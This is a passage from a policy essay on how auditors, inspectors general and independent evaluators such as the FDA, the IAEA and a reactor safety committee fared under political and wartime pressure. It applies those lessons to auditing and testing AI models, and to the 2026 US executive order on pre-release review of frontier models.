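The General Accounting Office, as the GAO was then called, had to check government payments one by one, using the vouchers that justified them. Roosevelt had hoped to abolish the office or change its role, but gave up in 1940, when he appointed Lindsay Warren, a leading congressman, to run it. The head of the office, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO* (2005), and so does not need to seek reappointment.

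Nobody tried to shut the office down during the war, but the work overwhelmed it. GAO's own history reports that 26 million vouchers arrived in 1943 and 61 million in 1944. Warren lengthened the workweek from 39 hours to 48 and expanded the staff from about 5,000 in 1940 to 14,904 in the spring of 1946. The backlog still reached an estimated 35 million vouchers by the end of the war.

Warren adapted by sending auditors to where the money was being spent. From August 1942, a new section worked in war plants and at construction sites, eventually at nearly 300 locations. In April 1943, he told Truman that subcontractors around Detroit were paying kickbacks to larger defense contractors to win work. Many of those larger contractors had cost-plus contracts, under which the government repaid their expenses and added a fixed fee, so taxpayers were probably covering the bribes. Warren proposed a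 ban, the Truman Committee supported it, and Congress passed it in 1946, after the war.

The pressure to clear the backlog also made audits less reliable. After the war, dismissed examiners told Congress that colleagues had stamped many railroad and freight vouchers as audited without examining them. Warren had to hire examiners again and repeat the work, which uncovered millions of dollars in overcharges. GAO had failed to check those vouchers properly even though it had kept its legal authority and gained staff.

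GAO later handed routine voucher checking to the departments. Its new auditors examined suspicious transactions, sampled the others and checked whether each agency's own controls worked. By 1951 the office had just under 7,000 employees, according to the GAO history.

### Iraq and Afghanistan

Congress created special inspectors general for the reconstruction of Iraq and Afghanistan, with staff in both countries. The Iraq office began in 2004 and closed in 2013. In its final major report it estimated that the United States had wasted at least $8 billion of about $60 billion in reconstruction money.

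In 2006 congressional negotiators added a clause to a long defense bill that would have closed the Iraq office in October 2007, while the war and the spending continued. Many lawmakers learned of the clause only after the president had signed the bill. Congress reversed the decision that December.

The Afghanistan office, which Congress created in 2008, kept better access to spending records than to evidence about the war itself. In 2015 the American command in Kabul classified figures on the Afghan forces that it had previously allowed the office to publish, then declassified most of them after an outcry. In 2017 it again restricted figures on casualties and troop strength. By 2019 the command had stopped assessing which districts the Afghan government controlled. The inspector general could still report what the United States had paid for barracks and fuel, but the public had lost one of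 the best measures of whether the policy was working.

In its last reports before it closed in January 2026, the office estimated that $26 billion to $29 billion of the roughly $148 billion for reconstruction had been lost to waste, fraud and abuse. Many of its earlier warnings had led to changes in individual projects, but the pressure to spend quickly remained.

The Commission on Wartime Contracting examined contracting in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars. Senators Jim Webb and Claire McCaskill, who proposed it, modeled it on the Truman Committee. In August 2011 the bipartisan commission estimated that the United States had lost $31 billion to $60 billion to waste and fraud on contracts and grants.

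The commission based that range on the $206 billion it expected to be spent on contracts and grants by the end of September 2011. It assumed that 10 to 20 percent of this was lost to waste and another 5 to 9 percent to fraud, for a combined loss of 15 percent (about $31 billion) to 29 percent (about $60 billion). The commission had found many examples of waste, but because the total rests on assumed rates, it is closer to an informed estimate than to an audit finding.

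### The pandemic watchdog

In March 2020 Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief act and created the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of inspectors general from across the government, to oversee the spending. On 30 March the council of inspectors general chose Glenn Fine, the acting inspector general of the Pentagon, to lead it. About a week later President Trump gave Fine's Pentagon post to someone else. Fine was no longer an inspector general, so he could not chair the committee.

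The committee kept working for several reasons. The statute let the council's chairman, not the president, choose a replacement, and the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, took over as acting chairman. About twenty other members still had their own offices, staff and legal powers. Congress had already provided $80 million. Several agencies also held records of the payments, so the committee could compare them even if one agency was slow to help.

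In January 2023, the committee's analysts used that comparison to identify $5.4 billion in loans to applicants who had used 69,323 questionable Social Security numbers, but the loans had already gone out. The inspector general of the Small Business Administration later estimated that the agency had paid more than $200 billion to potentially fraudulent borrowers. Checking the Social Security numbers before lending would have prevented some of those losses and might have taken very little time.

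In July 2025 Congress extended the committee to 2034. Its design would protect it less well if a president removed many inspectors general at once, as Trump had done that January, than if he replaced one of its many members, as he had done in 2020.

### Ukraine's nine days

Ukraine's anti-corruption bodies faced a more direct attack during the full-scale invasion. After its 2014 revolution, Ukraine created the National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU), which investigates senior officials, and the Specialized Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office (SAPO), which supervises NABU's cases and prosecutes them in a dedicated court. The country cannot hold elections under martial law, in force since February 2022, so voters could not remove a government that interfered with these agencies.

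In June 2025 NABU charged Oleksiy Chernyshov, a deputy prime minister and close friend of President Volodymyr Zelensky's family, over a land deal. On 21 July the security service, the SBU, searched the premises of both bodies without warrants and accused two NABU detectives of misconduct linked to Russia. The next day parliament voted 263–13 for a law that it had not made public beforehand, and Zelensky signed it that evening. OSW's *Ukraine* (2025), an analysis from a Polish research institute, sets out what the prosecutor general gained:

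- access to every NABU case, which he could share with any other prosecutor
- power to give NABU's investigators binding instructions
- power to move a case to another agency if they disobeyed.

Both bodies still existed in law, but a presidential appointee could now direct their cases. He had taken office a month earlier and was widely considered close to the president's staff.

Zelensky argued that the law was necessary to fight Russian infiltration. That concern was reasonable in a country under attack, and the SBU had accused one detective of passing classified information to Russian intelligence. Some people in the military supported the searches. But moving a bribery case to another prosecutor does not help find spies, and the government could have pursued the two detectives without taking control of every file.

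The law's timing suggests another motive, for which the evidence is circumstantial but strong. According to media reports, NABU was preparing charges against Timur Mindich, a close associate of Zelensky and co-owner of the television company Zelensky helped found. Sukhov (2026) reports in *What does Ukraine's latest corruption scandal tell us about how Zelensky governs?* that legal experts saw the law as an attempt to stop such investigations.

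#### The reversal

Thousands of people protested in Kyiv and other cities that evening, in the first large anti-government demonstrations since the invasion. Two days later Zelensky proposed a bill to restore the two bodies' independence. The Kyiv Independent's *Following street protests, Zelensky signs law restoring independence of anti-graft bodies* (2025) reports that parliament passed it 331–0 on 31 July, in its first livestreamed vote since the invasion. Zelensky signed it the same day. A lawmaker from his party had told the newspaper that most colleagues backed the first bill without fully understanding it and believed that Western partners had approved it.

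The threat of losing foreign money gave the protests unusual force. According to OSW, the EU warned that Ukraine might lose loans backed by income from frozen Russian assets, and the International Monetary Fund warned that it could withhold $4.8 billion. Ukraine also wants to join the EU, which treats independent anti-corruption bodies as a condition of membership. The effects of the protests and the money are hard to separate, because European governments grew bolder once Ukrainians began protesting.

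The restoration was incomplete. The prosecutor general can still reassign a NABU case if war prevents the bureau from working, though OSW considers this very unlikely. Staff must take a lie-detector test every two years using a method the SBU approves, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian parliament approves law on restoring independence for key anti-corruption agencies* (2025). The SBU also had six months to run background checks on employees with access to state secrets, according to ZMINA's *Ukrainian parliament supported the return of NABU and SAPO independence* (2025). These checks address infiltration more directly than the July law did, but they give the SBU, which NABU investigates, some influence over NABU's staff.

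#### What the two bodies did next

In November 2025, NABU and SAPO disclosed Operation Midas, an investigation into bribery at Energoatom, the state nuclear power company. Mindich fled to Israel shortly before NABU charged him. Andriy Yermak, Zelensky's chief of staff and the second most powerful person in the government, resigned that month, and investigators charged him with corruption in May 2026. In August they charged a deputy chief of staff, Iryna Mudra.

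NABU and SAPO finished the main Midas investigation on 4 November 2026. They allege that a group demanded 10 to 15 percent of contract values and passed more than $111 million and almost €12 million through an office in central Kyiv (h.ua, *НАБУ і САП завершили досудове розслідування у справі «Мідас»*, 2026). In December, the anti-corruption court approved the first verdict in the case, a plea agreement with Dmytro Basov, who gave evidence against other suspects (Коцюруба, *Перший вирок у справі "Мідас"*, 2026). In a separate $2.7 million bribery case, Vsevolod Kniaziev, a former head of the Supreme Court, agreed in July to a plea deal that includes prison time (Kostezh, *Ukraine’s Ex-Chief Justice Enters Plea Deal in $2.7M Bribery Case*, 2026).

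These cases are good evidence that NABU regained working independence, since it later charged people closer to the president than those it had charged before July 2025. They are weaker evidence that it stopped the corruption. *How Ukraine’s biggest corruption scheme persisted despite all odds* (Sukhov, 2026) reports that NABU recordings suggest Mindich kept considerable influence after he fled, including over a state-owned bank. Mindich and most of the other suspects have not stood trial.

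Pressure on the two bodies continues by other means. A coalition of watchdog groups reported in November 2026 that the anti-corruption court had issued more verdicts in 2025, but it also listed NABU detectives whom other agencies had suspended, detained or bugged (Katola (2026), in *Days before the EU grades Ukraine, watchdogs flag trouble with a condition*). The SBU also sought access to the court's entire internal database, according to RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Security Service Sought Access To The Anti-Corruption Court's Restricted Database*. NABU has sent a case against a former SBU cybersecurity chief to court, and it alleged on 4 November that a criminal group had bribed senior SBU, police and prosecution officials (NV's *NABU implicates senior SBU and police officials in alleged bribery network* (2026)). Each side therefore has an interest in discrediting the other, so outsiders should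 be cautious about accusations from both.

The EU still has leverage over Ukraine. Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine aims to finish EU talks by 2028. Brussels agrees*, reports that on the same day the EU accepted Ukraine's aim of finishing membership talks by 2028, on condition that Ukraine's parliament stops delaying reforms. The United States has no comparable lender or partner that could make it restore an overseer. In a country that pays for its own wars, the pressure would have to come from voters, courts, or a legislature willing to withhold money.

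### What an AI auditor would need to read

An audit could suit AI in an emergency because it doesn't have to delay deployment. In the grid case, an auditor could arrive three months after the ministry received the model and ask which version the ministry used, what the unfinished tests had found, who decided to skip the remaining tests, and how the model behaved. If the company had overwritten that version and deleted its logs after 30 days, she could not answer most of those questions.

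Spending leaves vouchers. Unsafe training or deployment can leave logs, test results and incident reports, but only if somebody creates and keeps them.

| Question | What the auditor needs to read | How the record can fail |
|---|---|---|
| How did the developer train the model? | Training data sources, methods, changes to safeguards, and staff objections | The developer treats them as trade secrets |
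| Which model did the operator use? | A dated list of versions and settings, with a stored copy of each version | The developer overwrites old versions |
| What did testers find? | The test plan and raw results, including failed and abandoned tests | Managers pass on only a favorable summary |
| Who accepted the risk? | A signed decision, with the reasons and the evidence available at the time | Officials agree by telephone |
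| What did the model do? | Logs of inputs, outputs and actions, and of human approvals | The operator deletes them or never turns logging on |
| What went wrong? | Reports of accidents and near misses, with later corrections | Staff fear punishment or have no duty to report |

The auditor would also need enough technical help to understand these records, clearance to read any secret parts, and a way to rerun tests on the stored model. Rerunning the tests matters because a false report can look as convincing as a true one, as Carnegie-Illinois's false steel records did.

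Financial records are easier to audit than AI records because a payment usually involves a payer, a recipient and a bank. An auditor can compare three sets of books, and the recipient has a reason to ask if the money does not arrive. An AI developer, by contrast, may hold the only copy of a test result. If it never ran the test, no document shows what the test would have found. An auditor can then prove only that the test is missing, and only if a law, contract or published plan required it.

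The standard for judging AI systems is also less clear. Truman's staff could compare the price of a barracks with the original estimate, but experts may disagree about how often a model can fail before it is unsafe. An auditor could avoid part of that dispute by checking whether the developer followed its own published safety framework, as California's SB 53 already requires of large developers. The auditor could also ask the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board which AI requirements it has waived, and then check what happened to each affected system afterward.

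No auditor could read every log of a model that handles millions of requests a day. GAO's postwar method of sampling ordinary records and closely examining suspicious ones would work better than having staff stamp every record. Automated tools could search the remaining logs, though the auditor would have to test those tools too.

GAO could recover overcharges from the railroads years after the war. If an untested model shuts down hospitals along with the grid, an auditor can explain the failure and help prevent another, but cannot undo the harm. Someone therefore has to test the model for such faults before the ministry uses it.

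## Independent evaluators under pressure: reactors, standards, vaccines and nuclear inspection

An independent evaluator tests whether something is safe or works, and does not answer to the people who build or use it. Unlike an auditor, an evaluator usually has to finish before anyone uses the product, so the evaluation uses up time in a schedule that someone else has promised to keep. In the grid case, an evaluator who needed three weeks would make the ministry miss its Friday deadline.

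An evaluator's findings are also easier to dismiss than an auditor's. An auditor can point to a missing invoice, but someone testing a new technology often has to report that nobody knows yet whether it is safe, and a manager in a hurry can take that as permission to proceed.

Officials put this kind of pressure on an American reactor committee, the National Bureau of Standards, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The pressure arose from an emergency or a war only in the FDA and IAEA cases.

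### The reactor committee and the Fermi plant

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a nuclear reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, between Detroit and Toledo. They planned to name it after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The government's small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted the previous November, within two seconds, after an operator used the slower of two ways to shut it down.

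The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to decide on the permit, but Congress had also told it to promote nuclear power. It took safety advice from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a part-time group of outside experts that it had set up. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, the committee reported on 6 June that there was not enough information to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public.

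The members disagreed about whether experiments could settle their doubts before the reactor was due to start. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist and one of the optimists, thought the only serious safety argument against a license was that nobody had built a prototype. He wrote that new technologies always produce surprises, which can be "matters of apparently trivial detail".

Risk estimates could not have settled the dispute either. For a study that the AEC sent to Congress the following March, researchers asked reactor experts for the yearly odds that a reactor would release large amounts of radioactive material outside its containment building. Many refused to guess, and the few who answered gave odds ranging from one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

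#### A groundbreaking before the permit

Democrats in Congress were attacking the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, because they thought private companies were building reactors too slowly and other countries were getting ahead. On 28 June, before the AEC had decided on the permit, Strauss told a House subcommittee that Cisler's group would break ground on 8 August and that he would attend. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the safety committee's conclusions to the same subcommittee to support a request for more research money.

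The AEC then tried to keep the rest of the committee's letter private. It refused to give Michigan's governor a copy. It sent one to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency, but asked the members to keep it confidential. They returned it. AEC officials argued that advisers would be less candid if they expected their advice to become public, and that outsiders would misread one letter from a long technical exchange.

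On 1 August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one. Murray voted against it, and the fifth commissioner was seriously ill. The permit let the companies build the reactor but not run it until they had resolved the safety problems. Rogers McCullough, the safety committee's chairman, told his colleagues that he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice, and called the result "temporarily a happy solution". The AEC had therefore overridden the committee less completely than its critics claimed. But a permit to build weakens the evaluator's later position, because refusing an operating license then means writing off a finished plant.

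#### The 1957 law

Senator Clinton Anderson, who had led the Joint Committee during the dispute and had a long feud with Strauss, wanted Congress to establish the safety committee by statute and require it to review every power and test reactor. He also wanted the committee's reports to be public and the AEC to hold a public hearing on each application. The AEC opposed all three proposals.

Anderson got them by attaching them to a law that the AEC and the industry badly wanted. The Price-Anderson Act limited companies' liability for a nuclear accident and provided government money for damage beyond what private insurers would cover. A General Electric executive had told Congress that without such a law the company would stop work on a large plant in Illinois. The AEC accepted Anderson's additions, and President Eisenhower signed the act on 2 September 1957.

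The new duty took effect quickly. That November, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards issued *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957), a letter reporting under the amended law on a test reactor planned near Sandusky, Ohio. Anyone can still read it and four other letters from that autumn on *ACRS 1957 Letter Reports*, a page run by the NRC, the AEC's successor as nuclear regulator.

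The committee gained a secure position and a public voice, but it could not veto reactor licenses. The House overwhelmingly rejected Representative Chet Holifield's proposal to bar the AEC from licensing any reactor that the committee had reported against.

To win this, the committee had needed a commissioner willing to disclose its findings, a senator who disliked the AEC's chairman, and a bill that industry could not do without. The reform came too late for the Fermi plant. Labor unions challenged the plant's permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. In October 1966 a metal plate that designers had added late as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, but the accident resembled the kind of surprise that Brooks had described.

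### The battery additive

The National Bureau of Standards, the forerunner of NIST, tested AD-X2, a powder that the California businessman Jess Ritchie sold as a way to revive car batteries. It published its finding that the powder did not work. In early 1953 the new commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, forced out the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, over the finding. Weeks claimed that the Bureau had been prejudiced against the product (Martin, 2025).

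Weeks also thought the Bureau gave too little weight to the market, where Ritchie had many satisfied customers. Their satisfaction was weak evidence, because careful recharging alone can revive a run-down battery.

This was political pressure during the Cold War, not an emergency measure. President Truman's Korean War emergency was still in force, but Weeks did not need its powers to demand a subordinate's resignation.

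According to NIST, nearly 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave with Astin, and their departure would have ended several militarily important programs. The Bureau's Visiting Committee, a group of outside scientists and industrialists, demanded that Weeks reinstate him. Weeks agreed to keep Astin temporarily and to let the National Academy of Sciences review the tests. On 1 May the American Physical Society's council declared that scientists must investigate "without shading" their conclusions under political pressure, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024).

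Weeks first said the reprieve would last a few months while he looked for a replacement, Time reported, but that summer he announced that Astin would stay. In the fall, the academy's eleven-member committee called the Bureau's tests "excellent" and the additive "without merit" (*Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS*, Physics Today, 1953).

Weeks backed down before the academy confirmed that the Bureau was right. The threatened resignations probably mattered more than the quality of the battery tests, because the government needed the Bureau's military work. An office that only tests products would have had much less leverage.

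Publishing its test results drew the Bureau into the AD-X2 dispute, but also helped it win. NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome* compares the affair with another dispute over the Bureau's tests and finds that both arose because the Bureau published results in a form available to the public. Outside scientists could not easily have defended those results without seeing them. During the dispute the Bureau completed a further study, *Report on Battery Additives*, dated 16 April 1953. Under a restriction on its cover, only the Commerce Department, which Weeks ran, could release it to the public.

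### The FDA in 2020

In a public health emergency, the FDA still evaluates drugs and vaccines, but the law lets it apply a lower standard. The FDA normally requires strong evidence from trials before it approves a product. In an emergency, it can authorize one sooner if it is "reasonable to believe" that the product "may be effective" and the FDA judges that the likely benefits outweigh the risks. It can revoke the authorization if the product stops meeting that test (JURIST's *FDA revokes emergency use authorization for 2 medications to treat COVID-19* (2020) quotes the provision).

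#### Hydroxychloroquine

In March 2020 President Trump was promoting the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19. On 28 March the FDA authorized doctors to give doses of it and the related drug chloroquine from the national stockpile to some hospitalized patients who could not join a trial.

BARDA, a part of the health department that develops and buys emergency medicines, had made the request, although its director, Rick Bright, had objected to imports from factories the FDA had not inspected (Associated Press, *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus*, 2020). *How the F.D.A. Stood Up to the President* (Kaplan, LaFraniere and colleagues, The New York Times, 2020) describes the authorization as giving in to Trump despite a lack of evidence.

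In early June a large British trial found that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths among hospitalized patients. On 15 June BARDA asked the FDA to revoke the drug's eleven-week-old authorization, and the agency did so the same day, as its letter to BARDA confirmed (FDA 2020).

The FDA's defenders can point out that doctors had almost nothing else to offer in March, and that the law required only that the drug might work. The quick reversal also shows some of the value of being able to revoke an authorization. But authorizing a drug encourages patients to take it outside trials, which can slow the research into whether it works.

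#### Two months of vaccine data

In September 2020 a small team of FDA scientists wrote guidelines for companies that wanted emergency authorization for a COVID-19 vaccine. Companies would have to follow at least half of the people in the main trial for two months after their last dose, because serious side effects of vaccines usually appear within about six weeks. Trump had promised a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November, and the rule made it almost impossible to authorize one by then.

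Trump's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, told FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn to drop the guidelines, saying they were unnecessary and would cause delay, according to officials who spoke to Kaplan and colleagues. Meadows also complained that they changed the rules while trials were under way, Zimmer and Weiland (2020) reported. That objection is reasonable in general, because companies plan trials around the standard they expect to meet, but it was weaker here because the FDA had already told the companies about the two-month standard in letters.

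A 2019 executive order let the White House hold up guidance documents, so the scientists used the briefing papers that the FDA publishes before its outside panel of vaccine experts meets. They put a shortened version of the guidelines in an appendix, changed the title, and described it as a summary of advice already given to companies. The panel was due to meet on 22 October. The scientists posted the papers on 6 October, more than two weeks before the meeting, and gave the White House about an hour's notice.

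The appendix showed every company which standard the FDA meant to apply, though it lacked the weight of formal guidance (WHYY's *FDA discloses vaccine guidelines blocked by White House*). The White House cleared the full guidelines later that day. Trump called them "Just another political hit job!" in a tweet that night (Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020)).

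Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked and applied for authorization on 20 November, once it had the required two months of data. If the company would otherwise have applied at once, the standard delayed the application by about eleven days. More than a thousand Americans were dying of COVID-19 each day, so the delay was serious, though the first doses were so scarce that an earlier start would have protected few people immediately. Some of the outside experts thought two months was too short, according to Citeline's *COVID-19 Vaccines*.

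#### Why one standard held

The FDA had the same commissioner, the same emergency statute and the same president in March and in October, so these cannot explain the difference. Several other things had changed:

- Drug companies wanted the vaccine standard. Johnson & Johnson and Merck asked the White House to release it, and their industry's trade group wrote a public letter. A company with a successful vaccine would suffer if the public thought a rival had cut corners. No company had a similar reason to fight for stricter treatment of hydroxychloroquine, an old and cheap drug.
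- The FDA set the vaccine standard before it had any vaccine to judge. Lowering it later would have required a visible change of mind. In March it had no published threshold for hydroxychloroquine beyond the vague words of the statute.
- Healthy people would take the vaccine, and polls showed that many distrusted it. FDA scientists could argue that a weaker standard would leave doses unused.
- Hahn had just been embarrassed. In August he greatly exaggerated the benefits of another treatment, blood plasma from recovered patients, and had to correct himself. He then took White House calls himself to shield his staff, and eight senior FDA officials publicly warned against political interference.

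The election also protected Hahn for a few weeks, because firing him would have looked bad. Resisting might have been riskier in a president's first year.

The scientists' route depended on a public meeting of outside advisers, which a later official could cancel. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat, complained in May that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had canceled one such meeting within weeks of taking office. House Energy and Commerce Democrats also cited reports this year that the FDA had blocked publication of research finding COVID-19 and shingles vaccines safe. These are accusations from political opponents, but twelve former FDA commissioners, who served under presidents of both parties, have also objected to the agency's recent changes to vaccine policy (House Energy and Commerce Democrats, 2025). Republicans alleged at a 2024 hearing that the Biden administration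 had interfered too, by pressing officials to rush a COVID-19 vaccine for children, according to Fox News.

### Nuclear inspectors in two wars

The IAEA, a United Nations-linked agency, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons and advises them on nuclear safety. Its inspectors can work only where a government, or an occupying army, lets them in.

#### Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion. Its six reactors produce no power, but they still need electricity to keep the fuel cool (Reuters, *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link*, 2026). The IAEA has kept experts at the plant since September 2022. Its 37th team, which had four people, arrived in November 2026 under the protection of Russian troops, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti.

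The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant lost its last outside power line on 25 November 2026 and switched to diesel generators. It was the plant's 28th complete loss of outside power in the war. The IAEA negotiated its ninth local ceasefire there, which took effect on 5 December, and sent a team to observe the repairs (Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026)). Outside power returned after eleven days, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026). Diesel for the generators had been limited. On 1 December the plant told the IAEA that it had received 100 tonnes, reportedly the first delivery since March.

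The inspectors have stayed because they are useful to both armies. Neither wants a radiation leak, and each can accept a repair plan from the IAEA that it would not accept from the other. In return, the agency accepts limits. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that its technical mandate prevents it from blaming either side for attacks on the plant. Plant managers have at times kept inspectors out of parts of the site. The inspectors can report a danger and help arrange repairs, but they cannot order anyone to stop shooting or leave.

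#### Iran

In Iran the IAEA has a stronger legal right to inspect but much less access. A treaty requires Iran to let the agency verify its nuclear material. But within weeks of the Israeli and US bombing of its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and it has not let inspectors into the bombed sites. Israel and the United States began attacking again on 28 February 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at Bushehr, an undamaged power plant.

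The most worrying gap in inspection concerns 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Grossi has estimated that it could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to make them. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but it has been unable to do so for nearly a year and a half. It also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had to cancel a visit planned for the day the strikes began (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)).

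The damage to inspections may outlast the ban. Inspectors normally keep an unbroken record of nuclear material with cameras, seals and repeated measurements. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the agency's board in November that the agency had lost this "continuity of knowledge". If inspectors returned and found 400 kilograms of material, they would still have to work out whether the rest was buried under rubble, used up or hidden.

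Iran's government argues that normal inspections are "materially impracticable" while it is under attack, according to a report by Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). In November the government added that talks could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. It has also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and asked the IAEA to protect the confidentiality of its work. The argument has some force, because an attacker could use a report on where Iran keeps its uranium to choose targets, and one of the four governments demanding access had bombed the sites.

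Grossi answers that access is Iran's "legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)), and he has said there is no technical reason to keep inspectors out. The September visit to Bushehr showed that inspectors could work in the country, although Bushehr runs on low-enriched Russian fuel and is much less sensitive. Any government under threat could use Iran's position to hide material, and such governments have the strongest reasons to build a bomb. In November the IAEA proposed "incremental steps" toward renewed inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

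### What helped the evaluators

| Evaluator | Legal basis | Publication | Outside allies | Physical access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor committee, 1956 | None of its own; the AEC set it up | The AEC withheld its letter | A commissioner, members of Congress, unions | Design plans and data from a smaller reactor | Permit granted; Congress protected the committee in 1957 |
| Bureau of Standards, 1953 | Statute, but its director could be forced out | Results already public | Staff, scientists, the National Academy | Full, in its own laboratory | Director kept his post; finding upheld |
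| FDA, hydroxychloroquine | Statute with a low emergency standard | No detailed standard in advance | Few | Very little trial data | Gave way, then reversed after eleven weeks |
| FDA, vaccines | The same statute | Standard published in advance | Drug companies, outside experts | Data from large trials | Standard held |
| IAEA, Zaporizhzhia | Consent of those who control the site | Regular public statements | Both armies want to avoid an accident | A few experts on site, with limits | Inspectors remain |
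| IAEA, Iran | Binding treaty | Reports to member states, widely leaked | Western governments, one of them at war with Iran | None at the bombed sites | Access lost |

These cases are few and hand-picked. Historians and reporters tend to write about evaluators who fought back, because those who quietly soften a finding give them little to report. So the famous cases probably make evaluators look tougher than they usually are. Even the Pentagon's test office, which is established by statute and has allies in Congress, lost most of its civilian posts.

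With that caution, a statute alone seems to protect evaluators less than the 1957 reform might suggest. Iran is legally bound to admit inspectors, and the FDA gave way at one time and held firm at another under the same law. The 1957 statute did more for the reactor committee because it required publication, so the AEC could no longer overrule the committee in private.

The evaluators' most effective allies needed a credible evaluation for their own purposes. Vaccine makers needed the public to trust their products, and both armies at Zaporizhzhia need someone to arrange repairs. An AI company that sells mainly to the public might defend an outside evaluator because it too needs public trust, but it would have less reason to if its main customer were a defense ministry in a hurry.

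Publication and allies cannot make up for lost access. The inspectors' absence from Iran's bombed sites is public knowledge, and several powerful governments want them back, but nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where the uranium is. An AI evaluator could lose access far more easily. Outside testers often reach a model through the developer's own computers, so the developer can shut them out by canceling an account. If it let them back in a year later, they would face a problem like the inspectors', having to establish which models the developer had trained in the meantime and which of those the government was using.

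## When testing a model turns into control over its release

An evaluator that loses access to a product can no longer tell anyone whether it is safe. It can also gain so much power over the product that outsiders have reason to distrust its findings, and the US government moved a long way in that direction in its dealings with AI companies in 2026.

Testing means finding out what a model can do and how it fails. Advising means recommending what others should do about the results. Release control is the power to decide whether, when, and to whom a developer may offer a model.

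Suppose a tester gets a new model to break into a power company's software in 12 of 100 attempts. If her job is only to test, she reports the success rate and the method. If her job is to advise, she recommends that the developer wait for better safeguards. If she controls the release, she can forbid it.

A crisis pushes testers toward controlling releases because someone has to act on test results quickly. An official who reads a result during a wave of cyberattacks expects much more blame if the model causes another attack than if its release is delayed. A new law would take months, while the testing office already has the model and the experts. So the official asks the developer to delay the release, and the next developer expects the same request.

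Once a tester can block a launch, she has a stake in her own findings. If she approves a model in March and a serious fault turns up in June, it reflects badly on her. Developers have less reason to show her a model's weaknesses, since she could block the launch because of them. Her agency may also want to use the model. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict over the Fermi reactor, because it both licensed nuclear power and promoted it.

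Combining testing with control over release can still work. The FDA does both for medicines, but under a statute, and a company can challenge a refusal in court. American law had no comparable process for AI models when the first alarm came.

### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could exploit flaws in major operating systems without human guidance. The company gave it to about 50 organizations so they could find and repair flaws in their software. When Anthropic wanted to add about 70 more, the White House objected, citing national security. It also questioned, as a customer would, whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the model's existing users and the government.

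The administration had not settled who should test such models. On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. A day later the Commerce Department announced that CAISI, its civilian testing office, had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Tillipman's *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) recounts that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models, and was to be the companies' main contact for testing.

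Trump was due to sign an executive order on voluntary government review of AI models before release on 21 May. The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called him. Sacks reportedly told him the industry feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing and help China catch up, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. The draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model before release. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30.

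The text of Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has three main provisions on frontier models:

- Agencies must build a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
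- Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.
- Nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license, permit or preclearance for new models.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't define "trusted partner" or limit how long early access can last. A developer and the government could therefore agree to restrict a model to trusted partners indefinitely.

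The denial of licensing power also means only that this section of the order creates no such power. Another section preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, including export laws.

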